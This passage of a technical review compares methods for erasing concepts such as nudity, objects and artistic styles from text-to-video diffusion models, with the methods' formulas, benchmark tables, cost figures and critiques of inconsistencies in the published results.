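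These scores don't measure whether an erased concept returns for a few frames. The tests with adversarial nudity prompts are more informative, because a clip counts as nude if a detector flags any of its frames. Across seven sets of such prompts, VideoEraser left nudity in 11% to 39% of clips, compared with 56% to 96% for the unedited model.

Most of the removal comes from the guidance. In the garbage-truck test, the unedited model scored 73.9 for the target. The prompt edit alone lowered the score to 48.4, the guidance alone to 11.9, and both together to 3.9. The prompt edit alone also lowered the score for other objects the most, from 73.6 to 49.7, while the guidance alone lowered it to 60.2.

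On CogVideoX-5B, VideoEraser cut the score for chain saws from 64.0 to 0.1 and for French horns from 69.5 to 0.5, while barely changing scores for other objects. Chen and Feng found it much weaker on CogVideoX, where 70% of its garbage-truck clips failed their test. VideoEraser's object tests use the short prompt "a video of" plus the object's name, while Chen and Feng adapted their prompts from an image benchmark. Longer prompts might make the 1% threshold harder to reach, as in SAFREE, but neither paper tests the effect of prompt length.

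### SIRUS

Chen and Feng's method, SIRUS, also combines a prompt edit with altered guidance. The user supplies aliases for the target concept. SIRUS inserts them into template sentences such as "a video of [alias] in a scene", encodes the sentences and collects the vectors at the alias positions. The main directions among these vectors span the concept's subspace. This may work better than encoding the name alone, because the vectors come from words in context.

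For each new prompt, SIRUS first looks for tokens that exactly match an alias, then for tokens that point in nearly the same direction as the subspace. If it finds neither, it can select a few weaker matches. It then subtracts an adjustable share of each selected token's component in the subspace and leaves the other tokens unchanged.

Among tokens that SIRUS selects by similarity, a weaker match leads to stronger suppression in the later stages. This may help with paraphrases, but a harmless prompt that slightly resembles the target could also receive some of the strongest suppression.

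During sampling, the model makes a third prediction, for a reference prompt that describes the target. SIRUS retrieves the stored target descriptions most similar to the selected tokens and blends them with the empty prompt. The correction is then

d = v(reference) − v(prompt′)

guided v = ordinary guided v − η × schedule × d

where η is a strength setting. Before applying d, SIRUS limits its size to a multiple ρ of the prompt's own effect, v(prompt′) − v(empty), and smooths it over successive steps.

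SIRUS can apply this limit to the whole clip or to each frame separately. Suppose a clip has two latent frames and ρ is 1. The prompt's effect has size 1 in both frames, and the correction has size 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A per-frame limit cuts the first correction to 1 and leaves the second at 0.5. A whole-clip limit scales both corrections by the same factor, to about 1.4 and 0.23, so the second frame loses more than half its correction because the concept is strong in the first. The per-frame limit should therefore leak less, but Chen and Feng do not compare the two options or say which one their results use.

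SIRUS applies the correction at full strength in the early steps, fades it out along a cosine curve and then switches it off to protect texture and motion. VideoEraser instead corrects only the later steps, to preserve the layout. Neither paper tests both schedules on the same method.

In Chen and Feng's tests on CogVideoX, described earlier, SIRUS outperformed VideoEraser at removing every target. The table shows their results for nudity, judged by the same four-frame rule, when they took out one component at a time.

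| Version | Clips that pass | Frames with nudity | Frames that keep their person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SIRUS | 80% | 15.9% | 78.5% |
| Without reference prediction | 42% | 47.6% | 87.9% |
| Without the staged search for tokens | 56% | 34.4% | 81.4% |
| Without prompt edit | 62% | 31.2% | 75.4% |

The reference prediction contributes most to erasure, which agrees with VideoEraser's result that guidance removes more of the concept than the prompt edit does. The reference prediction also causes some of the damage, since more people remain in the clips without it.

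With SIRUS, an average of 73.6% of clips passed on Wan2.2, close to the 70.4% on CogVideoX. Pass rates were highest for Van Gogh's style (98%) and garbage trucks (94%), and much lower for churches (52%) and parachutes (50%). Chen and Feng don't give pass rates for the unedited models, which makes the style result hard to interpret. If Wan2.2 rarely imitates Van Gogh convincingly, many clips would pass without any erasure.

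### CGCE

Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure (CGCE) changes only the encoded prompt, once, before denoising starts, so the edit doesn't vary by denoising step or frame. Nguyen and Patel point out that methods that rely on the guidance formula fail on models such as FLUX, which are trained to work without a second prediction. CGCE also works on these models because it doesn't change the guidance.

CGCE is the only method here that needs training, and it trains a small classifier rather than the generator. A language model writes 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, such as "A woman cooking in the kitchen" and the same sentence with "nude woman". The classifier learns to detect the target concept from a prompt's encoding. It has between 0.5 million and 9.5 million weights and works with any generator that uses the same text encoder.

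When a user enters a prompt, the classifier estimates the probability that it contains the target. If the probability is at most 0.5, the encoding goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise CGCE edits it in the direction that lowers the probability:

g = token importance × gradient of the classifier's output

new encoding = encoding − η × (‖encoding‖ / ‖g‖) × g

Token importance concentrates the edit on the words most closely related to the target. CGCE repeats the update until the probability falls below the threshold or it reaches a maximum number of rounds, though one or two rounds are usually enough.

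Dividing by ‖g‖ cancels the gradient's size, so each update moves the prompt encoding by η times the encoding's norm. Nguyen and Patel set η to 1 for HunyuanVideo and 2 for CogVideoX. These steps are large. A single update on CogVideoX moves the encoding by twice its norm, which could change much more than the target concept.

The step size η matters most when the classifier wrongly flags a prompt. With the T5 encoder that CogVideoX uses, the classifier flagged 11.3% of 30,000 ordinary image captions. Nguyen and Patel argue that these errors do little harm because the gradients for harmless words are tiny, but their formula cancels that effect. On the captions wrongly flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.4, CGCE lowered the score for how well images match their text from 31.8 to 30.7. This loss is modest, but η was only 1 in that test.

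The video tests covered only nudity. The table shows the percentage of frames that a detector flagged for two sets of prompts: the detailed "Gen" prompts from the T2VUnlearning tests and the sexual prompts from SafeSora.

| Prompts and backbone | Unedited | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen, CogVideoX-2B | 28.1 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Gen, CogVideoX-5B | 36.4 | 23.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
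| Gen, HunyuanVideo | 59.9 | 29.8 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| SafeSora, CogVideoX-2B | 23.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| SafeSora, CogVideoX-5B | 22.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SafeSora, HunyuanVideo | 21.3 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

CGCE has the lowest rate in every row, by a wide margin for the Gen prompts on CogVideoX. But Nguyen and Patel don't report whether these clips kept the people, the scene or the motion. Such large edits to the prompt could have removed the person along with the nudity, as T2VUnlearning often did.

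### The cost of each clip

Sampling-time methods add computation to every clip, whereas fine-tuning does most of its computation once, before anyone uses the model. The amount added per clip depends mainly on the number of predictions per step. Chen and Feng timed one clip per method on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | Backbone | Time per clip | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | CogVideoX | 3 min 1 s | – | – |
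| SAFREE | CogVideoX | 3 min 2 s | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| T2VUnlearning | CogVideoX | 3 min 14 s | 7.2% | 59.7% |
| SIRUS | CogVideoX | 3 min 44 s | 23.8% | 9.8% |
| VideoEraser | CogVideoX | 4 min 23 s | 45.3% | 6.9% |
| Unedited | Wan2.2 | 12 min 23 s | – | – |
| SIRUS | Wan2.2 | 16 min 1 s | 29.3% | 1.3% |

VideoEraser makes three predictions at every step instead of two, which should add about 50% to sampling time. Its paper reports increases of 49% on CogVideoX, close to Chen and Feng's figure, and 35% to 51% on four older models. The paper notes that running the predictions in parallel would remove the delay, but this would require more hardware and would not reduce computation. SIRUS adds less time because it drops the third prediction once its schedule ends. If all predictions take equally long, its 23.8% increase implies the third prediction ran for roughly half the steps.

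CGCE's compute time for video is unpublished. On images, its classifier took 440 seconds to train, and sampling took 2.76 seconds per image, compared with 2.73 seconds for models with edited weights. Since CGCE changes the prompt only once, the extra sampling time should be negligible for video too.

For heavy use, fine-tuning soon takes less total time than methods that need a third prediction. T2VUnlearning takes four hours to train but generates each clip 30 seconds faster than SIRUS, so it saves time overall after about 480 clips. The four hours are for an older GPU, so the number of clips needed is probably lower. A sampling-time method takes less time for someone who wants a few clips without a particular object, or a different target for each customer.

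The same flexibility makes these methods easy to undo. The generator can still produce the concept, so an operator can restore it instantly by turning the method off, and anyone else with the weights can do so by clearing the negative prompt or running the standard sampling code. These methods therefore suit companies that run the model on their own servers and control the sampler, and *VideoEraser* recommends its method to such service providers.

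## Finding and editing the internal features that carry a concept

Every layer of a generator computes a vector of numbers for each token, known as the token's activation. Some erasure methods edit these activations directly. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that adding "naked" to a prompt shifts the activations by roughly the same vector whatever else the prompt describes. If so, subtracting the part of an activation that lies along the direction removes the concept and leaves the rest. For an activation x and a direction r of length 1,

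edited x = x − λ × (x · r) × r

The product x · r measures how much of r the activation x contains. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the edit, which removes that part completely at λ = 1.

The hard part is finding a direction that represents only the concept. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for nudity and one for the presence of a person. The ideal direction for nudity is (1, 0). But if the word "naked" also makes the person more prominent, the measured direction might be (0.8, 0.6). The table shows the edit with each direction at λ = 1.

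| Content | Activation | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Clothed person | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−0.96, 1.28) |
| Nude person | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (−0.24, 0.32) |

For the clothed person, x · r is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6) removes 36% of the person signal, although there was no nudity to remove. The nude person loses 84% of the person signal. In a real model, this could make the person disappear along with the nudity.

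### The low-rank refusal vector

Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, estimate the direction from a handful of prompts and write its removal into the model's weights. The name comes from research on language models, which found a single direction linked to refusing requests. The procedure needs no training and takes about 0.4 GPU-hours:

1. Write five pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "Naked woman bathed in warm sunlight" and the same phrase without "naked".
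2. Run the model on all ten prompts and record the activations at a chosen layer, u for each unsafe prompt and s for its safe partner.
3. Average the five differences u − s to get the refusal vector r.
4. Project r onto a subspace meant to isolate the concept, which gives r*.
5. Scale r* to length 1, call the result q, and replace the weight matrix W that reads the activation:

W′ = W × (I − λ × q × qᵀ)

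Applying the new matrix gives the same output as subtracting the direction from the activation and then applying the old matrix. The edit therefore adds no sampling time, and a user who downloads only the edited weights has no separate module to switch off.

The refusal vector also picks up any other difference between the prompts in a pair. Two of the five gore pairs replace darkness with light as well as removing the blood, so the vector probably contains some of the difference between dark and bright scenes.

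The projection in step 4 is supposed to remove such extras. It projects onto the k leading directions of C_r − α × C_e. The matrix C_r describes how the five differences vary from pair to pair, C_e describes how activations vary across neutral prompts, such as ones about dogs or trees, and α sets how much weight C_e gets. In the two-number example, projecting onto the first axis alone would turn (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives the ideal direction, (1, 0).

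The published formulas don't quite do this, because they subtract the average difference, which is the refusal vector itself, before computing C_r. If all five pairs gave exactly the same difference, C_r would be zero and hold no information about the concept. Also, five differences with their average removed span at most four dimensions, yet the best results came with k = 100. Unless the code treats each token as a separate sample, most of those 100 directions must come from the neutral prompts or from noise.

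The ablation suggests that the projection contributes less than the refusal vector. On pornography prompts, GPT-4o judged 44.7% of the unedited Open-Sora model's clips unsafe. The refusal vector alone lowered this to 18.0%, and the full method lowered it to 13.4%.

On Open-Sora, the refusal vector cut the average share of unsafe clips across five categories from 48.9% to 12.6%, while the Fréchet video distance barely changed (164.5 before, 160.4 after). Facchiano and colleagues report that this is 12.9 points lower than NullSCE, a fine-tuning method that left 25.5% of clips unsafe. However, NullSCE has no result for gore, one of the refusal vector's best categories. On the four categories with results for both methods, the refusal vector's average is 14.4%, which is about 11 points lower than NullSCE's.

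On ZeroScope, an older video model, the refusal vector lowered the unsafe share of clips for SafeSora prompts from 68.1% to 9.9%, while SAFREE lowered it to 43.1%. Facchiano and colleagues also adapted UCE by applying its edit to ZeroScope's text encoder. On sexual prompts, the adapted UCE left about as many unsafe clips as the refusal vector (8.9% and 9.1%), but it raised the Fréchet video distance from 61.0 to 103.3, while the refusal vector raised it to 63.5.

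Removing too many directions at once causes damage. The distance for prompts about dangerous actions rose from 220.5 to 250.3 with four refusal vectors, and to 579.4 with five.

λ is the same in every frame, but the amount removed from each token is proportional to how much of the concept it has along q. At λ = 1, none of that component remains in any token. This proportional removal avoids the simplest form of the uniform suppression described earlier.

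However, the direction r cannot change between frames, because the formulas use one vector per prompt. It is the same for a parachute that is opening and one that is drifting away. If the representation of the drifting parachute lies partly along another direction, that part remains, but only in those frames. The blocks after the edit might also rebuild the concept. Facchiano and colleagues found that intervening at layers 17 and 18 was most effective, and they left Open-Sora's 38 single-stream blocks unchanged.

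Their results combine GPT-4o's verdicts on individual frames into one verdict per clip, so they cannot show whether either problem occurs. Li and colleagues' example of a parachute returning mid-clip came from a model edited with this method.

### Splitting an activation into sparse features

A refusal vector is an average, so it blends everything that the pairs have in common. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the ingredients. It is a small network that learns to reproduce an activation after passing it through a much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units, or features, may be active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, so that

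activation ≈ z1 × f1 + z2 × f2 + z3 × f3 + …

where f1 is the direction of the first feature, z1 is its activity, and most of the z values are zero. Ideally, one feature responds to parachutes and another to open sky, and an editor can subtract the first without touching the second.

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* applies this idea to the text encoder of image models. Its autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero.

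### CLEAR: choosing which layer to edit

In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) use a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of a video model. Their method, CLEAR, also searches the encoder's 24 blocks for the best one to edit. They argue that each concept stands out from the rest of the prompt's meaning at a particular depth.

A language model first writes pairs of prompts, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute. The autoencoder has 131,072 features. CLEAR rates each one by its activity on the prompts without the target:

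shared = activity of this feature / highest activity of any feature

specific = 1 − shared

Suppose three features have activities of 4, 1 and 0 on the prompts without parachutes. Their shared ratings are 1, 0.25 and 0, and their specific ratings are 0, 0.75 and 1. On the parachute prompts, their activities are 4, 2 and 3. Weighting these by the ratings gives a shared total of 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.5 and a specific total of 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1 = 4.5. The separation loss is

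loss = log(1 + shared total / specific total)

which is log 2, or 0.69. In a block where the third feature responds to parachutes with an activity of 9, the specific total is 10.5 and the loss falls to 0.36, so CLEAR prefers that block.

To avoid training 24 autoencoders, CLEAR trains one for all the blocks and gives each block a preference weight. Each update draws a random mixture of blocks weighted toward the preferred ones, trains the autoencoder on that mixture, and then raises the preference weights of blocks with a low loss. The mixtures become more one-sided during training until a single block dominates. The process takes about two hours per concept on an H100 GPU.

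During generation, CLEAR subtracts the features at the chosen block in proportion to their specific ratings:

edited activation = activation − γ × Σ (activity × specific × direction)

The default γ is 10, so CLEAR subtracts ten times its estimate of the concept. The results are sensitive to γ. On Wan2.2-5B, NudeNet flagged 28.4% of frames at γ = 8, 11.1% at γ = 10 and 3.2% at γ = 12. Raising γ from 10 to 12 also nearly halved the match between clip and prompt, from 0.175 to 0.093.

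A feature gets the full specificity rating of 1 whenever it is inactive on the prompts without the target, whatever it represents. If those prompts never mention snow, a snow feature counts as fully specific to parachutes, and the edit would subtract it ten times over from a prompt about skiing. The paper's main tables don't rule this out, because they report quality on prompts that name the target.

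For objects on CogVideoX-2B, Xie and colleagues report that the target still appeared in 7.1% of frames with CLEAR, compared with 7.4% with T2VUnlearning and 56.2% with the unedited model. The ten per-class rates for T2VUnlearning average 7.4%, as reported, but those for CLEAR average 8.2%, so either one of the CLEAR rates or its overall figure must be wrong. The per-class rates are consistent with 340 frames per class, or 3,400 in total, so the reported gap of 0.3 percentage points is about ten frames, less than one 17-frame clip.

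CLEAR's advantage is more evident in picture quality, where it scored 0.468 on an automatic measure, compared with 0.391 for T2VUnlearning and 0.551 for the unedited model. It also removed more on Wan2.2-5B, leaving the targets in 12.8% of frames, compared with 24.5% for T2VUnlearning.

CLEAR is less effective against indirect requests for nudity. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts with CogVideoX-2B, it lowered the share of flagged frames only from 31.8% to 22.2%. T2VUnlearning did much better on prompts from the same benchmark in Ye and colleagues' own tests.

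The evidence that each concept has its own best depth is mixed. CLEAR chose block 2 for springer spaniels, block 6 for parachutes and block 18 for nudity. A manual search that tried every fourth block found one that removed more in all three cases:

| Target | CLEAR's block | Target remains | Manual choice | Target remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer spaniel | 2 | 4.8% | 12 | 0.0% |
| Parachute | 6 | 18.4% | 8 | 15.8% |
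| Nudity | 18 | 10.9% | 16 | 4.2% |

The manual choice for nudity scored lower on image quality (0.561, compared with 0.681), so CLEAR may have found a reasonable compromise there. But when Xie and colleagues tried 11 different blocks, block 18 left nudity in 32.9% of frames, more than any other block. They do not explain why the figure for the same block and model is 10.9% in another table.

Simple linear classifiers trained on each block to tell nudity prompts from others had error rates of at most 4.5%, and below 1% from the sixteenth block onwards. Nudity is therefore easy to separate at every depth and easiest in the last third of the encoder, which does not suggest that any one layer is special.

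CLEAR makes its edit in the text encoder, before any frame exists, so every frame and denoising step receives the same altered prompt. If the edit removes all trace of the parachute from the text, only the denoiser's own associations, such as the one between skydivers and parachutes, can bring it back. If some trace remains, the denoiser can use it more in some frames than in others, and CLEAR cannot correct for this. Xie and colleagues report frame averages for CLEAR, which cannot show how often this happens.

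### EraseSAE: using features to locate the concept

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a sparse autoencoder inside the video transformer, where each activation has a position in the picture and in time. The autoencoder has a context branch that learns to reproduce the background and a concept branch that learns to reproduce whatever the context branch leaves out in the region that shows the target. During training, *EraseSAE* finds that region from the model's attention to the target's name, as T2VUnlearning does. A penalty discourages the concept features from responding outside the region or to other targets.

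Each target has its own reserved group of features, from which the method picks the most distinctive. It scores them as follows:

score = μ × max(0, log(μ / baseline))

Here μ is the feature's average activity in the target region, and the baseline is its highest activity on plain backgrounds or any other concept. A feature with μ = 2.0 and a baseline of 0.2 scores 4.6, while a weaker feature with μ = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01 scores 2.0. A feature with μ = 3.0 and a baseline of 3.5 scores zero because it responds more strongly to something else. The method also drops features that respond in too few of the sample clips.

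Wang and colleagues describe the chosen features as monosemantic, meaning that each represents a single concept. In their test with five celebrities, an average of 76% of a chosen feature's activity came from the celebrity it was chosen to represent, compared with 37% for features from a standard linear autoencoder. A feature that responded equally to all five would score 20%. The chosen features are fairly selective, but about a quarter of their activity came from the other four celebrities.

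Subtracting the features, as CLEAR does, barely worked here. On HunyuanVideo, it lowered the share of frames with nudity from 68.1% to 51.3%. EraseSAE instead uses the features to find the concept and changes the guidance there. At each step within a chosen part of the denoising process, it combines two maps, one showing where the chosen features are active and one showing where the context branch is not. Applying a threshold gives a mask M of 1s and 0s, as in T2VUnlearning. The prediction becomes

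v = v(prompt) − s × (v(prompt) − v(safe)) × M

where v(safe) is the prediction for a harmless alternative prompt. At s = 1, the masked region follows the harmless prompt and the rest of the clip follows the original one. This reduced nudity to 7.1% of frames.

The best results are in preservation. SSIM, a measure of how closely the pixels match the unedited clip, was 75.0 out of 100 on CogVideoX-5B, and no other method scored above 47.0. The gap was smaller on HunyuanVideo, 65.7 compared with 60.7 for T2VUnlearning.

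| Backbone | Measure | Unedited | T2VUnlearning | EraseSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | Frames with nudity (%) | 28.25 | 2.88 | 2.62 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Ordinary objects recognised (%) | 79.91 | 51.98 | 77.80 |
| HunyuanVideo | Frames with nudity (%) | 68.13 | 10.89 | 7.13 |
| HunyuanVideo | Ordinary objects recognised (%) | 83.88 | 77.33 | 80.61 |

EraseSAE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is as easy to undo as the sampling-time methods, although Wang and colleagues claim it is as permanent as methods that retrain the model. Their claim that the added time is negligible holds on CogVideoX-5B, but on HunyuanVideo the time per frame nearly doubles, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds, because the method needs a second prediction at every step.

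EraseSAE can vary its edit between frames more sharply than the other three methods. It applies either the full correction or none at each position in each frame, and it recalculates this mask as denoising proceeds. It can therefore follow a parachute across the picture without editing frames that have no parachute.

But the autoencoder processes each frame separately, and the training loss that discourages sudden changes over time applies only to the context branch. The only continuity in the concept's features comes from the transformer's activations, which already mix information between frames. If the features fail to respond when a person turns around, the mask misses those frames, and they follow the original prompt unchanged. The concept could then return briefly but completely, whereas an edit that is slightly too weak everywhere would leave only a faint trace.

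Wang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before they combine the maps and apply the threshold, but they do not say whether they do this for each frame or for the whole clip. Rescaling over the whole clip could let a strong response in one frame push a weaker one in another frame below the threshold. They report only frame-averaged rates, so the size of this problem is unknown.

### CleanVideo: an edit that depends on the clip

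CleanVideo also edits activations in the video transformer, but instead of deleting a concept it moves the activation towards a harmless substitute. The inserted modules change an activation h to

h′ = h + Rᵀ × (g ⊙ (A × h + b − R × h))

R contains 4 perpendicular directions for CogVideoX-2B and 12 for the larger backbones. R × h gives the activation's coordinates along these directions, and A × h + b gives the coordinates it should have for the substitute. The gate g contains a number from 0 to 1 for each token and direction, which sets how far the activation moves. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

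The gate is the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

g = visual factor × step factor × prompt factor

The gate is the product of three factors and sets how far a coordinate moves toward the substitute's value. The visual factor depends on the token's activation and the prompt, the step factor on the denoising step, and the prompt factor on the prompt alone. If a coordinate is 2.0, the substitute's is 0.5, and the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the gate is 0.648 and the coordinate moves to 2.0 − 0.648 × 1.5 = 1.03. If the visual factor is only 0.2 in another frame and the other two are unchanged, the gate is 0.144 and the coordinate falls only to 1.78.

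The training data consist of 500 prompts that contain the target, each paired with a substitute, and 300 prompts whose output should stay the same. GPT-5.1 writes the target prompts, including indirect ones such as "in their birthday suit", and the substitutes. For "A nude woman swimming", the substitute puts her in a swimsuit. The first loss trains the modules so that the model's prediction for the target prompt matches the original model's prediction for the substitute. A second loss pushes the gates towards zero on the 300 prompts to preserve, and a third keeps the modules from relying on only a few directions.

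The choice of substitute makes a large difference. When the target was a chainsaw, prompts that left it out reduced it to 6.8% of frames. Replacing it with an axe left it in 19.1%, and adding "without chainsaw" left it in 28.3%. The last result probably reflects how poorly text encoders handle negation, since a phrase that names the chainsaw still evokes one.

The table gives any-frame rates in percent. CleanVideo's rate is the lowest in every row, including against the sampling-time methods in the same tests.

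| Target and prompts | Backbone | Unedited | T2VUnlearning | CleanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, SafeSora | CogVideoX-2B | 20.3 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Nudity, SafeSora | CogVideoX-5B | 20.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Nudity, SafeSora | HunyuanVideo | 26.8 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | CogVideoX-2B | 32.7 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | CogVideoX-5B | 39.9 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | HunyuanVideo | 61.6 | 37.3 | 7.9 |
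| Objects | CogVideoX-2B | 73 | 31 | 10 |
| Objects | CogVideoX-5B | 82 | 28 | 17 |
| Objects | HunyuanVideo | 76 | 36 | 8 |
| Styles | CogVideoX-2B | 92 | 15 | 6 |
| Styles | CogVideoX-5B | 93 | 33 | 13 |
| Styles | HunyuanVideo | 97 | 26 | 14 |

The style figures are the least reliable because they conflict with the frame-averaged rates in *CleanVideo* on all three backbones, as described earlier for CogVideoX-2B.

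A separate test supports the claim that CleanVideo removes styles without destroying the scene. Its prompts paired a style with an object, such as a garbage truck in the style of Picasso. Across six combinations of backbone and style, the style's any-frame rate fell from 94% to 10%, while the classifier recognised the object about as often (63% before erasure and 62.5% after). A single set of modules can also erase several targets. When one set was trained on five objects together, those objects remained in 4.0% of frames on average, compared with 32.1% for T2VUnlearning.

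CleanVideo's edit can vary between frames only through the visual factor, because the step and prompt factors are the same for the whole clip at any given step. The experiment that replaces the visual factor with a constant is therefore the most relevant to leakage. With this change, the chainsaw remained in 20.8% of frames, compared with 6.8% for the full method. For nudity on HunyuanVideo, the any-frame rate rose only from 7.5% to 9.8%.

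This test is flawed because the constant was 0.5. A factor close to 1 wherever the chainsaw appeared would fall by half, making the edit weaker as well as less selective. A fairer comparison would retrain the module without the visual factor or choose a constant that gave the same average strength.

The training and test clips all have only 17 frames (five latent frames), so the visual factor had to handle little variation over time. Its performance on clips of 49 or 81 frames is untested.

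## Erasure that treats frames differently

CleanVideo and EraseSAE adjust their edits to each frame's content. Two other methods address temporal leakage by weighting some frames more heavily in the training loss. EraseAnything++, which Fan and colleagues built for Open-Sora, emphasizes the first frame. FADE, which Li and colleagues built for Wan2.1, emphasizes the frames where erasure is currently weakest. It also lets the edit's strength vary between frames during sampling.

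### What EraseAnything++ trains

EraseAnything++ extends an earlier method for the image model Flux. It trains a LoRA adapter with two removal losses and two preservation losses:

- The first removal loss is ESD's negative-guidance objective, with η = 2.
- The second adds up the attention that other tokens pay to the target's words, so training reduces it. The training program also shuffles the words of each prompt, so that the adapter cannot simply learn to ignore one position in the sentence.
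- The first preservation loss keeps the model's predictions for unrelated prompts the same as before.
- The second is a contrastive loss on internal attention features. Its purpose is to make the features for "nude" resemble those of three unrelated concepts, chosen by GPT-4o, and differ from those of a synonym such as "naked".

The published formula for the contrastive loss is the logarithm of the similarity to the unrelated concepts divided by the similarity to the synonym. Minimising that would have the opposite of the intended effect, so the code presumably flips the sign.

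For video, the method first applies these losses to single latent frames:

frame loss = Σ w[f] × (removal loss on frame f + preservation loss on frame f)

The weights w[f] add up to 1. They could be equal, or follow the model's attention, but Fan and colleagues set w[1] = 1 and the rest to zero. They call the first frame the anchor. A second group of losses then covers the whole clip of T latent frames:

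clip removal loss = ‖v_new(clip, concept) − target‖² + 0.01 × (1/T) × Σ attention[f]

clip preservation loss = ‖v_new(clip, unrelated) − v_old(clip, unrelated)‖² + contrastive loss

Here v_new is the prediction with the adapter, v_old is the original model's prediction, and the target is the negative-guidance target for the whole clip. These losses weight all latent frames equally.

The method therefore treats frames differently only during training. The finished adapter has no input that identifies the frame it is processing. Fan and colleagues list only the text stream's query and key projections in the dual-stream blocks for training, so attention between video tokens keeps its original weights. They say the clip-level stage fine-tunes the model's temporal pathway, but if their list also covers the video version, training changed how every frame attends to the prompt.

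### The constrained gradient step

Fan and colleagues balance removal against preservation with a rule from *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025). Let g_e be the gradient of the removal loss and g_p the gradient of the preservation loss. Each update moves the weights by −α × d, where α is the step size and d solves

maximise g_e · d − ½‖d‖², subject to g_p · d ≥ −ε

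The constraint allows the preservation loss to rise by at most about α × ε per update. The exact solution is

d = g_e + λ × g_p, with λ = max(0, (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²)

Suppose g_e = (2, −1) and g_p = (0, 1). Following g_e alone would harm the preserved content because its second component points against g_p. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, λ is 0.95 and d is (2, −0.05), so the update keeps all of the harmless part and 5% of the harmful part. If g_e were (0, −1), directly opposed to g_p, a tolerance of zero would give d = (0, 0) and training would stall, while a tolerance of 0.05 would allow a small step.

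Computing both gradients would double the cost of each update, so the method adjusts λ by watching the preservation loss:

new λ = max(0, λ + β × (rise in preservation loss / α − ε))

It then takes one gradient of the removal loss plus λ times the preservation loss. This is in effect a weighted sum whose weight rises when preservation worsens, so the limit holds only approximately. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but Fan and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales them.

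Their tests on Open-Sora show the effect of the tolerance. Object Class is the VBench score for generating ordinary objects.

| Tolerance ε | Frames with nudity (%) | Drift rate (%) | Object Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.56 | – | 90.52 |
| 0 | 24.86 | 11.42 | 90.18 |
| 0.02 | 20.13 | 8.65 | 89.94 |
| 0.05 (default) | 17.29 | 7.18 | 89.43 |
| 0.10 | 15.94 | 6.94 | 87.66 |
| 0.20 | 14.27 | 7.53 | 84.31 |

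Even at zero tolerance, training removes more than half the nudity, so complete stalls seem rare. Above a tolerance of 0.05, each further reduction in nudity does much more damage to the model's ability to draw ordinary objects.

### The drift test

Fan and colleagues measured drift on 129-frame clips, so the opening tenth is 13 frames. They ran four tests, two for nudity with different prompt sets and two for objects with different classifier rules. The row for clean openings is an average over the four tests because they do not publish that figure for each test.

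| Measure | EraseAnything++, full | EraseAnything++, first frame only | T2VUnlearning | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean openings | 90.6% | 88.2% | 85.9% | 78.4% |
| Drift: nudity, Gen | 7.18% | 23.57% | 7.86% | 12.48% |
| Drift: nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 3.76% | 10.91% | 4.42% | 5.36% |
| Drift: objects, top class | 6.71% | 24.38% | 8.63% | 14.72% |
| Drift: objects, top five | 3.89% | 15.26% | 5.74% | 9.15% |

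With training on the first frame only, 88.2% of clips opened without nudity, but it returned later in 23.57% of those clips for Gen prompts. Adding the clip-level stage cut this drift rate to 7.18% and slightly raised the share of clean openings, to 90.6%. Because the shares of clean openings are similar, the drift rates can be compared fairly, and the clip-level losses clearly reduce late returns of nudity.

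The drift rate leaves out clips that fail from the start. A rough estimate of the share of clips that show the concept anywhere is

1 − clean openings × (1 − average drift rate)

This puts the share of clips that show the concept at about 28% for the first-frame version, 14% for the full method, 20% for T2VUnlearning and 30% for VideoEraser. VideoEraser drifts about half as often as the first-frame version but shows the concept in about as many clips. About two thirds of the full method's remaining failures are already present in the opening frames, and drift accounts for the rest.

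T2VUnlearning trains on whole clips and gives the first frame no special weight, yet its drift rate for Gen prompts is less than one point higher than that of EraseAnything++. Most of the protection against drift therefore seems to come from training on the whole clip.

### Baselines that match another model

EraseAnything++ leaves nudity in 17.29% of frames for Gen prompts and 8.04% for Ring-A-Bell prompts. In the same table, T2VUnlearning scores 19.73% and 6.97%, and negative prompting scores 36.00% and 11.75%. This comparison has a serious problem because all four baseline figures are identical to those Ye and colleagues published for CogVideoX-2B, a different backbone.

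The object results show the same pattern. The erasure and preservation scores for T2VUnlearning, SAFREE and negative prompting are identical to those in Ye and colleagues' CogVideoX-2B tests, as are the scores listed for the unedited Open-Sora model. Two backbones would not give the same results by chance, and the most likely explanation is that Fan and colleagues took the figures from the earlier paper. If so, their claimed lead in these tables comes from comparing methods on different models, and their object erasure rate of 94.15% has no valid baseline on Open-Sora.

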